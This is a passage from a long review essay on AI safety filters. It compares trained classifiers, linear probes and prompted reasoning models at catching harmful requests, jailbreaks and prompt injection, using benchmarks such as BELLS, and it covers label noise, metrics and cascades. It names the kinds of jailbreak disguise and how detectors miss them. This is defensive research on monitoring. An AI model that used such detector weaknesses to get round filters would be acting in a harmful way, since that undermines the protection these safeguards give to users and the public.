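False alarms rose as well. The probe flagged 0.8% of emails from the company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The probe could also miss undisguised harmful requests from new sources. It caught 91% of those in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench, both unfamiliar collections. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

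### Simply asking a general model

General language models learn from a far wider range of text than filters trained on labelled examples, which should help them with unfamiliar wording. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* with a benchmark called BELLS. They collected 990 plain prompts that were benign, borderline or harmful. The harmful ones covered 11 categories, including fraud, malware and weapons of mass destruction.

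The researchers then produced more than 5,000 disguised versions, or jailbreaks, of three kinds. One kind changes the characters of the text, and another presents the request as part of a story or role. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request to get it past a chatbot's defences.

The comparison covered five specialised products and six general models. The general models had to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for benign, without explaining their answers. The false positive rates below cover only plain, benign prompts.

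| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Disguised harmful prompts caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| NeMo (specialised) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
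| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (specialised) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| LangKit (specialised) | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard (specialised) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

The published table seems to have its two detection headings swapped, because its figures match the results by category only in the order given here.

LLM Guard caught most of the disguised prompts and almost none of the plain ones, so it was detecting the disguise rather than the harm. The team's blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that such products flagged anything inside a familiar jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. But several of them were built specifically to detect jailbreaks, so their failure on plain requests is unsurprising. Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison because Meta trained it to recognise harmful content. It was tested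 only on the plain prompts and caught about 63% of them, fewer than any of the general models.

Although general models did better in some comparisons, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large caught fewer disguised prompts than Lakera Guard did. GPT-4 may have had a small advantage because it wrote the first draft of the benchmark's labels.

None of the general models used a reasoning mode, and the instructions left them no room to reason in their answers. Their success is therefore evidence that broad knowledge helps, but it doesn't show whether deliberation does.

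### Trained filters catch up on plain requests

A year later, the specialised filters had caught up with general models on plain requests. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, again with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Alibaba's trained filter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones. The difference in detection could be due to chance.

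The general models still did better on disguised requests. This time the researchers disguised harmless requests too, and counted it as an error when a filter flagged one. The table gives averages over several collections of disguised prompts.

| System | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Disguised harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.5% | 7.6% |
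| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68.2% | 6.1% |
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| PIGuard (specialised) | 72.7% | 58.5% |

The median false positive rate was 14.2% for the general models and 50.4% for the specialised ones. On the benchmark's own collection, GPT-5 mini flagged 1.1% of the harmless prompts, close to the usual 1% limit, and caught 72% of the harmful ones. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 12.9% and caught only about 17%.

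However, Waibl and colleagues tested only dedicated jailbreak detectors on disguised requests, so Qwen3Guard and most of the other filters that did well on plain requests were not tested on them. Some operators might also be content to block disguised requests that are harmless, since few ordinary users disguise their requests.

Newer models weren't consistently better at catching attacks. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.2 but also caught fewer harmful ones, which could simply mean that its threshold for flagging is higher. Nearly every system failed on one disguise that changes the visual form of the text, and the median detection rate for it was 12%.

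Specialised detectors did better than general models on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a chatbot processes. PIGuard caught 92.1% of these attacks with 0.3% false positives, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the general models had to judge whether the text was harmful. Asking them instead whether it contained planted instructions might have narrowed the gap.

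### Swear words as a shortcut

Large models can rely on surface cues too. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) studied swearing and hatefulness separately, although the two often occur together. A complaint about a late train can contain a swear word without being hateful, and a polite sentence can say that a group of people has no place in a country.

The researchers tested four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on HateCheck, a set of sentences designed to expose such confusions. When they masked the swear words, every model missed more of the hateful sentences. Some of these extra misses may be legitimate, because masking a word can make a sentence less hateful. Adding a general swear word to a harmless sentence doesn't make it hateful, but it caused many false alarms, and accuracy fell more for the larger models than for the smaller ones.

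Llama Guard 3, a trained filter, was still the most accurate on the harmless sentences after this edit. It has 8 billion parameters, so its training on moderation labels seems to have helped more than extra size did.

Reasoning reduced the false alarms from added swear words in the larger models but often increased them in the smaller ones. It also lowered accuracy on harmless sentences that already contained swearing. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it had the models check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful. Ye and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

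### Ambiguous posts and precedents

Some content is hard to judge even when nobody has disguised it. In an example from *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026), someone says that every Indian person they know dances when they hear music. DeepSeek-R1 classed the remark as discriminatory, apparently because it generalises about a group, but the dataset labels it harmless.

Human moderators often handle such cases by recalling similar ones. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do something similar, using Chinese posts with many borderline cases about politics and prejudice:

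1. For each training post, they retrieved the 32 most similar labelled posts.
2. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an analysis that compared the post with these precedents. If it reached the wrong category, it had to try again without seeing the right answer.
3. The Qwen model learned to write these analyses, followed by the verdict.
4. Further training made it favour analyses that drew on precedents over ones that did not.

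The finished filter generates its own comparison cases as it writes, without looking anything up. The table gives average F1 for filters built from the same Qwen model.

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3 |
| Ordinary reasoning, then labels | 80.0 |
| Ordinary reasoning with reinforcement learning | 81.6 |
| Labels only | 84.2 |
| Reasoning from precedents (CARO) | 89.2 |

Ordinary reasoning did worse than no reasoning, even on ambiguous posts. Without any training on the task, DeepSeek-R1 also scored below DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason by default (77.1 against 80.3). The paper's headline gain of 24.9 points is over the untrained model, and the gain over training on labels alone is 5 points.

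Precedents may not explain all of those 5 points. After the first round of training on analogies, the filter scored 85.5, only 1.3 points above the version trained on labels alone. Having DeepSeek-R1 redo the analyses that had reached the wrong category added another 3.3 points, so cleaner explanations accounted for much of the benefit. Wu and colleagues also didn't test a filter that learned from the analyses but answered directly. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained a Llama filter this way, it did as well as when it wrote out its reasoning.

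Still, CARO is the best evidence so far that a suitable kind of reasoning can improve a trained filter. Its method is closer to an actuarial table than to open-ended reasoning, because it judges a case by the verdicts on similar ones. Unlike a table, though, the filter can invent a misleading precedent. The main test also used posts from the same collection as the training data, so it measured performance on ambiguous rather than unfamiliar content.

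### Exceptions and long conversations

Reasoning should help most with rules that have several conditions, but this part of the fifth prediction is still mostly untested. Reasoning helped a Llama filter apply policies that contradicted its training, but it barely helped DynaGuard with new business rules. Neither test varied the number of conditions. A direct test would add exceptions to the same rule one at a time and compare the same model with and without reasoning.

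Harm that emerges only over a conversation has received even less attention. Suppose a user asks when a colleague leaves the office, then which streets near it have no cameras, and later how to follow a car without being noticed. The first two questions could be innocent on their own. A filter that receives one message at a time can't connect the three questions, whether or not it reasons, so the operator first has to give it the whole conversation.

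A reasoning model that sees the whole conversation could gather the relevant remarks in its chain of thought before reaching a verdict. Neither BELLS nor BELLS-O tests this, because both use single messages. Kramár and colleagues included conversations when they tested probes for cyberattacks, which at least shows that developers are designing classifiers for conversations.

### Making new attacks familiar

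Classifier developers can respond to unfamiliar attacks by generating examples and training on them, as Anthropic does for its constitutional classifiers. According to the BELLS team's blog post, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to under 5% and raised refusals of real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. These are Anthropic's own results, and the team couldn't check them because the classifiers aren't public.

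Generated examples won't cover every attack, so developers also have to learn from the ones that get through. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor trained on about 200,000 examples and deployed in March 2026. Over the next three months, monitoring found threats that the filter had missed. The developers selected three new disguises and three kinds of harm that the filter didn't yet cover, such as help with gambling. They then trained six successive versions, adding one threat each time. This approach can keep a classifier current, but only after some attacks have succeeded.

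A classifier sometimes gives an unfamiliar attack a slightly raised score that is still below the threshold for flagging it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a simple classifier on three kinds of attack that it hadn't trained on. At its default threshold of 0.25, it caught every example of two kinds and none of the 60 examples of the third, which scored 0.05 on average. At a threshold of 0.03, it caught all 60, but an operator could use that setting only if very few harmless messages score above 0.03. On one of the other two kinds, recall fell from 100% to 7% without a separate step that decoded the text before classification.

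A linear probe is another way to handle unfamiliar content, because it can use what a large model learned in pretraining. Fomin compared a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with the same model prompted as a judge, and with Llama Guard. He tested the probe on each dataset after training it without that dataset. The table shows the share of attacks caught, with the false positive rate in the last row.

| Content | Llama Guard | Llama as a judge | Probe on Llama |
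|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Disguised requests | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions planted in documents | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The probe and the judge performed almost equally on disguised requests, at similar false positive rates. Llama Guard was by far the best on plain requests but caught less than a third of the disguised ones. We would expect this pattern from a filter that has learned one kind of content very well.

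The judge's poor result on planted instructions depends partly on its prompt. With four other prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of the planted instructions, with false positive rates between 1.4% and 18.9%. With the best usable prompt, it caught 46%, while the probe caught 68% at the same 3.5% false positive rate. The probe's results may somewhat overstate its performance, because even when one dataset is left out of training, the training data can still contain similar attacks from other datasets.

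### Knowledge or deliberation?

Some harmless requests are wrapped in text that looks like an attack. They are the closest test so far of the broken-leg case, in which one rare fact overrides everything else. General models recognised these requests as harmless much more often than dedicated detectors did, so broad knowledge helps with cases that a narrow training set doesn't cover.

But the general models did this with little or no reasoning, and Meehl's example of the professor in a hip cast doesn't require much thought either. The fifth prediction was that the reasoning model would have an advantage when a rare fact is decisive, but the evidence supports an advantage for large general models, whether or not they reason. The prediction remains largely untested for rules with several steps, where deliberation is more clearly useful.

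## Do moderation benchmarks give both sides a fair test?

Meehl required that the expert and the formula get the same information, and that the formula be tested on cases it wasn't built from. Moderation benchmarks appear to meet both conditions, because every filter receives the same text and developers keep the test items out of the training data. A classifier can still have an advantage if the test items come from the same sources as its training examples, and a reasoning model can lose points for following a policy that the annotators didn't use.

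### New messages from familiar sources

GuardReasoner was trained on the training portions of WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, Aegis and ToxicChat. The 13 benchmarks that Na used include test items from all four. WildGuardMix supplies three of the benchmarks (requests, responses and refusals), so six of the 13 come from the same datasets as the training data. A seventh, SafeRLHF, comes mostly from the researchers who made BeaverTails.

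The test messages are new, but they were collected and labelled in much the same way as the training messages. The review of diagnostic rules in medicine set a stricter standard, accepting only tests on patients from a different time, place or setting. By that standard, six of the 13 benchmarks offer fresh cases. Whether a benchmark's cases are fresh also depends on which data the filter was adjusted on. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) uses BeaverTails as its held-out test because its filters were adjusted on other datasets.

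Test results can depend heavily on whether the training and test data come from the same source. Fomin's probes, for example, performed worse on unfamiliar datasets. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a Llama filter on WildGuardMix. Reasoning did not improve its results on WildGuardMix's own test requests but helped considerably on OpenAI's moderation set. We would expect this pattern if familiar sources favour a classifier trained only on labels.

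The overlap doesn't invalidate Na's same-base comparison, since both versions of the model learned from the same corpus. But if reasoning helps mainly on unfamiliar sources, the overall average will understate that benefit, because half the benchmarks are familiar. Separate averages for the familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks would show whether this happened.

Prompted models may also have an unfair advantage. Most of these test sets have been online for years, so the models' pretraining data may include the items and their labels.

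### Short texts and simple rules

Na found that the LeanGuard encoder could match GuardReasoner 1B while reading at most 512 tokens of each item, roughly a page of text. Most public benchmarks use items that are short or have the decisive content near the beginning. Few of their items require a filter to connect a remark early in a long conversation with another much later.

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for assuming that each item breaks only one rule and that the rules are the same everywhere. A real post can be both a threat and a privacy violation, and a platform may allow something in one forum that it bans in another.

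Na concedes that current benchmarks may not be hard enough to reward reasoning. The finding that a single projection separates most harmful messages from harmless ones may therefore be due as much to easy benchmarks as to the nature of moderation. These benchmarks still suit an operator whose traffic is also short and simple. But a tie between reasoning models and classifiers on such messages is weak evidence of how they compare on long conversations or policies with several exceptions.

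### Labels from another policy

Each benchmark has its own definition of harm. A model that follows a different written policy will disagree with some labels even if it applies its policy perfectly. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, measured how often this happens.

Researchers at Reflection AI built Iris, a classifier that scores a message for 14 kinds of harm in a single pass. They compared it on ten public test sets with six models that accept a written policy, and gave all six Reflection's policy. They also had two of the six, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, check every label against the policy. Both models disagreed with the label on 16% of the items. In nearly nine out of ten of these cases, the benchmark's label was harmful, but both models classified the item as allowed. The disagreement rate was highest for HarmBench's requests, at 42%.

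The table gives average F1 on the four sets of requests, before and after the researchers removed the disputed items.

| Filter | How it answers | All items | Disputed items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | At once | 81.6 | 94.1 |
| Shieldstral 3B | At once | 81.9 | 87.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Reasons first | 77.9 | 94.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Reasons first | 77.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Reasons first | 76.7 | 93.5 |
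| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Reasons first | 72.2 | 88.6 |

With the original labels, Iris leads the best reasoning model by almost 4 points. Without the disputed items, the lead disappears.

Part of this change follows from the selection method, which removed items that DeepSeek and GLM both labeled differently from the benchmark. Qwen had no part in the selection, and its score rose by about as much, but it could still misread the policy in the same ways as the other models.

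The published counts also give an estimate of the best score a filter could get by following the policy faithfully. If it agreed with the two judges on every disputed item and with the benchmark on all the others, its average F1 on the original labels would be only 79. GLM came close to that, at 77.9. Iris and Shieldstral scored higher than 79, so they must have matched some labels that, according to the judges, contradicted the policy. Iris was trained on labels made under Reflection's policy, not on the benchmarks' own, so it may just flag more borderline requests.

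### Whose opinion is correct?

Even under a single policy, annotators disagree, and no later event, such as a prisoner's reoffending, settles which of them was right.

In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared how Bluesky's official moderation service and two of the researchers judged whether posts were rude. All three used Bluesky's definition, which covers crude or disrespectful language "without constructive purpose". Any two of them agreed on 83% to 92% of the posts. The language models in the study agreed with Bluesky on 84% to 91%, so these posts can't show whether a model is better or worse than a human moderator.

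A little algebra turns agreement into a limit on scores. Assume that each post has a correct label and that two annotators independently get it wrong with probability *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − *e*)² + *e*².

If two annotators agree on 83% of posts, each one's error rate, *e*, is about 9%. A perfect filter tested against one of them would score 91%. Label errors also shrink the differences between filters. A filter that is truly right on 95% of posts would score about 87%, and one that is right on 90% would score about 83%.

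Real annotators also share habits, such as treating every swear word as rude, so a classifier that learns these habits from their labels can score above the supposed limit.

Wrong labels distort results most when the test allows few false positives. For example, a test might have 1,000 messages labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless, with 20 of the harmless labels wrong. A perfect filter would score those 20 in the same range as the other harmful messages. A 1% limit allows only 10 false positives, so the threshold has to rise until half of the 20 fall below it. About half of the messages labelled harmful would fall below it too, so the filter's measured recall would be roughly 50%. If the filter gave every harmful message the same score, its measured recall would be zero, because any threshold low enough to catch them would also flag all 20 mislabelled messages.

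Figures from Ovalle and colleagues suggest this is a practical problem. The two judges considered 3.3% of the requests labelled safe to be harmful under Reflection's policy. The share was above 1% in eight of the nine test sets that contain safe items. Using unlabelled posts as harmless examples is no safer. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators judged 2.7% of a random sample of Bluesky posts unsafe.

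Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning models lose recall at 1% false positives. They used several of the same collections, so disputed labels may account for some of that loss. Disputed labels can't easily explain all of it, because the models were scored against the same labels when they answered directly. But such labels hurt a model most when its scores are bunched at the top, so they may have exaggerated the difference.

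### Different harms, different errors

The Bluesky study also shows how a model's errors depend on the type of harm. Chou and colleagues collected posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, intolerant or threatening, along with random unlabelled posts, and kept only English text. They gave a one-sentence definition of each category to GPT-4o and six reasoning models, including GPT-5 and the open gpt-oss-20b.

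On posts where the human moderators all agreed, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude ones but wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of the acceptable ones. For intolerance and threats, they wrongly flagged at most 2%, but most models missed considerably more of the violations. The study's abstract reverses this pattern. The same models would therefore look overcautious on a benchmark made up mostly of insults and lenient on one made up mostly of threats.

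These figures probably overstate the models' performance, because unanimous posts are the easy ones. Chou and colleagues also left out posts on which a model exceeded 10,000 tokens without finishing, including 43 in gpt-oss-20b's rudeness test, though a live filter would have to handle such posts. When a cloud provider's safety filter blocked a post, they scored the block as a "yes" from the model. This happened 255 times in GPT-5's test on threats, so its result there partly reflects Microsoft's filter.

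The labels may not all be human judgments either. Chou and colleagues inferred that humans made them, because Bluesky added more than 80% of them at least a day after the post appeared. But *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that part of the service applies fixed thresholds to a commercial classifier's scores. The paper's examples concern images, however, which Chou and colleagues excluded.

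The Bluesky test included no trained classifier, but Ovalle and colleagues compared both kinds of filter by type of harm. They used their own test set and let each filter flag at most 5% of safe items. Iris caught more harmful requests than any other filter in 11 of 14 categories. It trailed the best reasoning models on chemical weapons, cyberattacks and general illegal activity by seven, four and two requests respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance.

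The ranking of the other filters changed more. Qwen3.8-27B was the best of them on biological weapons and violence, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was the best on fraud and cyberattacks. Which harms a filter covers can affect its score even more than how well it detects them. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests general models and specialised filters on the same items, found that Google's ShieldGemma misses most of the harms in BeaverTails. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm and BeaverTails has 14, so a low overall score there doesn't mean the filter is bad at detecting the four it was built for.

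### How the winner changes with the metric

Changing only the measure can also reverse rankings on the same messages. Suppose two filters each score 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages. The first row of this invented table counts the messages above the threshold that meets a 1% false-positive limit.

| Score | Reasoning model: harmful | Reasoning model: harmless | Classifier: harmful | Classifier: harmless |
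|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 200 | 10 | 600 | 10 |
| Between 0.5 and the strict threshold | 700 | 50 | 220 | 90 |
| Below 0.5 | 100 | 940 | 180 | 900 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning model catches 900 harmful messages with 60 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.92. The classifier catches 820 with 100 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.85. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier catches 60% of the harmful messages and the reasoning model catches 20%.

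Reversals like this occurred on Ovalle and colleagues' test set, which includes many borderline items.

| Content | Filter | F1 | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Iris | 88.8 | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| Requests | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5 | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| Requests | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5 | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| Responses | Iris | 89.0 | 93.2% | 97.5% |
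| Responses | GLM-5.3-Flash | 81.3 | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| Responses | Shieldstral 3B | 71.0 | 65.7% | 76.3% |

On responses, GLM, a reasoning model, scores 10 points higher than Shieldstral on F1. Shieldstral is 17 points ahead at a 5% false positive rate, but GLM leads again at 10%. Two reasoning models swap ranks in the same way on requests.

A test at a single false-positive limit can favour a filter whose default rate is just below that limit. At its default setting, DeepSeek flags 8.6% of safe requests, which is within a 10% limit but above a 5% one. To meet the 5% limit, its threshold has to rise into the range where its scores are bunched together. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flags only 4.8% by default, so it meets the 5% limit without a threshold change. Researchers should therefore report recall at several limits.

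Iris leads in every column, which supports the prediction that a trained classifier wins when labels are plentiful and the policy stays the same. But Reflection wrote the policy, trained Iris on about 60,000 records labelled under it, and built the test. The reasoning models were given only the policy text. Language models labelled the responses in both the training and test data, although Reflection used different models for each.

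### A more decisive experiment

A better experiment would train two copies of one current frontier model on the same labels, one to reason before giving its verdict and the other to answer directly. Both would get the same amount of training, including reinforcement learning, and receive the same policy with every message. Testing the original model in both modes as well would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the reasoning.

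A fair benchmark would draw its test messages from sources absent from the training data and from dates after the model's pretraining ended. It would include long conversations, and policies with one, two, and three or more conditions. At least three annotators would label each message under the same policy that the models read. If three annotators each independently mislabeled 9% of messages, their majority label would be wrong on 2% to 3%. Researchers could report results separately for messages on which the annotators disagreed.

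The researchers would set the thresholds on a separate sample of harmless messages and then keep them fixed. They would also need far more harmless messages than most benchmarks contain. *SafeRoute* (2025) reports only 329 safe responses in HarmBench, even fewer than in XSTest. With 10,000 harmless messages, a 1% limit would allow 100 false alarms, and a 0.1% limit would still allow ten.

Several studies have run parts of this experiment, but none has run all of it. Sreedhar and colleagues came closest, because they also tried their matched filters on unfamiliar policies. However, they reported F1 rather than recall at a strict limit, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. Na's matched pair was smaller still, and the strict-threshold test compared different architectures. Chegini and colleagues used strict thresholds on the same model in both modes, but didn't train a separate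 copy to answer directly.

Ovalle and colleagues tested more recent models with different amounts of reasoning and got mixed results. At a 5% false positive rate, more reasoning lowered recall on harmful requests from 70.6% to 66.1% for Qwen3.8 and from 55.1% to 46.6% for DeepSeek. It raised GLM's recall from 41.2% to 51.2%, even though GLM hardly reasoned at the lower setting, writing only about 20 tokens per item. The loss of recall that Chegini and colleagues found in all nine of their models may therefore not occur in every newer model.

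## Should a reasoning model be allowed to overrule the classifier?

An operator can use both kinds of filter, with a trained classifier checking every message and a reasoning model correcting its mistakes. The sixth prediction was that this setup would lower accuracy if the reasoning model could overrule a good classifier whenever the two disagreed.

### Too many exceptions

The prediction comes from trials in which experts saw a formula's answer before giving their own. Goldberg's judges became more accurate when they saw his rule's answer for each patient, but every one of them would have done better by always following the rule. Leli and Filskov's rule for brain dysfunction classified 83% of patients correctly. When clinicians saw its answers, the inexperienced ones improved from 63% to 68% and the experienced ones from 58% to 75%.

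If the experienced clinicians overrode the rule on 20 of every 100 patients, they must have corrected 6 of its errors and changed 14 of its right answers to wrong ones to end up with 75 correct answers instead of 83. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians see too many exceptions, which is an easy mistake to make with a good rule. This rule was wrong about only 17 patients in 100, so an override chosen at random would be right 17% of the time. To improve on the rule, a clinician has to pick out patients for whom it is wrong more often than right, and there may be very few of them.

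*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides a much larger test. It studied bail judges in a large American city who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The aim was to release most people while avoiding misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A strict judge sees less misconduct by detaining more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, much as a fair test of two filters fixes the false positive rate. Because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers estimated it from other judges' results, which were comparable because the court assigned cases almost at random.

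On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The successful judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent offence while on release.

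A reasoning model that reads the same message as the classifier has no extra facts. An operator who wants useful overrides might therefore do better to show the model the earlier conversation or the account's history than to let it think longer.

### How often are a model's overrides right?

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) defines two rates for scoring overrides. The rescue rate is the share of overrides that turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the regression rate is the share that do the reverse. With only two possible verdicts, the rates add up to 100%, so overrides raise accuracy only if the rescue rate is above 50%.

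If the reasoning model may overrule the classifier at every disagreement, its verdict is always final and the classifier has no effect. The difference in accuracy between the two equals the share of cases that only the reasoning model gets right minus the share that only the classifier gets right. Unrestricted overrides can therefore help only when the reasoning model is more accurate than the classifier. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) uses the same arithmetic in comparing language models with a simple classifier on tables of data.

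None of the moderation studies discussed so far measured how often a reasoning model is right when it overrules a separately trained classifier. The closest evidence comes from Chegini and colleagues' untrained Llama model. When it reasoned, it removed far more of its own false alarms than it added, but it also missed more harmful items.

Better counts exist for money laundering. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compares language models with a trained combination of two decision-tree methods at spotting illicit transactions. On 2,556 transactions, either the trained classifier or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, was right, but not both. The language model was right on 433 of them (17%). Six other language models were right on 17% to 19% of such cases.

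The counts can also be split by the direction of the override:

| Change made by gpt-oss-120b | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| From legitimate to illicit | 410 | 2,064 | 17% |
| From illicit to legitimate | 23 | 59 | 28% |

Most of the disagreements arose because the language model flagged far more transactions, and a stricter threshold might have reduced them. Transaction records also suit decision trees better than chat messages would, and the test used a selected sample instead of ordinary traffic. The result shows how badly things can go when a language model can freely overrule a strong trained model, but the percentages may not carry over to moderation.

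In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a language model made the final diagnosis after two trained image classifiers gave theirs. When it rejected both, it was right in 3 of 22 cases with one language model and 3 of 17 with another. It was more useful when the classifiers disagreed and it had to choose between them. These counts are small, and the cases where it rejected both may have been unusually hard.

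### Three ways to combine two filters

Besides letting the reasoning model overrule the classifier freely, an operator can average the two filters' scores, use the reasoning model's verdict as another input to a formula, or use the classifier to decide which messages the reasoning model sees.

Averaging usually works on log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A log-odds of 0 means 50%, and 4 means about 98%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic combines a linear probe with a larger trained classifier:

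*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2 (about 12%), the combined score is 1.3, or 79%. Neither filter can easily overrule the other. The weights are close to equal, which fits Dawes's finding that exact weights matter little.

Averaging protects the classifier less well against a reasoning model whose scores are bunched at 0 and 1. If the second score were 0.0001, its log-odds would be −9.2 and the combined probability would fall to about 13%. A filter that is always nearly certain wins almost every disagreement, so averaging its raw scores comes close to allowing free overrides. (Averaging one model's own scores with and without reasoning recovers most of the recall lost to reasoning, but costs a full chain of thought.)

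Treating the reasoning model's verdict as one more variable avoids this. Einhorn did something similar when he used a formula to weight the pathologists' observations. Suppose a reasoning model catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 10% of harmless ones. If its errors are unrelated to the classifier's, a verdict of "harmful" multiplies the odds of harm by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a verdict of "harmless" divides them by 9.

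If the classifier gives a message a 97% chance of being harmful, the odds are about 32 to 1. A "harmless" verdict from the reasoning model reduces them to 3.6 to 1, which is still a 78% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the reasoning model can change the outcome only when the classifier's probability is between 10% and 90%. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the verdict should get less weight. A regression on a few thousand labelled messages can estimate how much less.

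Both methods need the reasoning model to read every message, unless the operator skips the ones where its verdict couldn't change the result, which is roughly how a cascade saves money.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

In the simplest cascade, the classifier passes most messages immediately and sends only the suspicious ones to the reasoning model, which blocks or clears them. Suppose the classifier has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and the reasoning model has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate on the messages it receives. The cascade blocks a message only if both stages flag it, so its overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% and its overall false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%.

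In the imaginary stream of one million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, the first stage sends 950 harmful and 49,950 harmless messages to the second stage, or 5.1% of the total. If the first stage costs 1 unit per message and the second costs 100, the average cost per message is 1 + 0.051 × 100, or about 6 units, compared with 100 for running the reasoning model on everything.

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
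|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 |
| Cascade, independent errors | 85.5% | 0.5% | 855 | 4,995 |
| Cascade, second stage confirms half the false alarms | 85.5% | 2.5% | 855 | 24,975 |

The last row shows what happens if the two stages make the same mistakes. Both might flag a question about protecting a dog, for instance, because it contains the word "poison". A reasoning model that flags 10% of ordinary harmless messages could then flag half of the harmless messages that the classifier has already flagged. In the worst case it would confirm every false alarm, and the operator would be paying for a second stage that didn't reduce the false positive rate. The operator therefore has to measure the reasoning model's false positive rate on messages that the classifier has flagged.

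The second stage also can't recover the 50 harmful messages that the first stage let through, so recall can't exceed 95%, however good the reasoning model is. The operator can raise this limit by lowering the first threshold. If that raised the first stage's recall to 99% and its false positive rate to 20%, the cascade would have 89.1% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and the average cost would rise to about 21 units.

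A cascade can work even though free overrides fail, because its first stage is designed to flag too much. Leli and Filskov's rule produced the most likely classification for each patient, and 83% of those classifications were correct. In the cascade, 98% of the flagged messages are harmless. A flag only sends a message to the reasoning model for a decision, so clearing the message doesn't overrule the classifier.

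For the same reason, a high rescue rate proves little in a cascade. Clearing flagged messages at random would be right 98% of the time. In the example with independent errors, the reasoning model clears 44,955 harmless messages and 95 harmful ones. This is worthwhile unless missing one harmful message is more than about 470 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Missing an insult on a forum is almost certainly not that bad, but missing instructions for making a biological weapon may well be.

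### How long the second opinion takes

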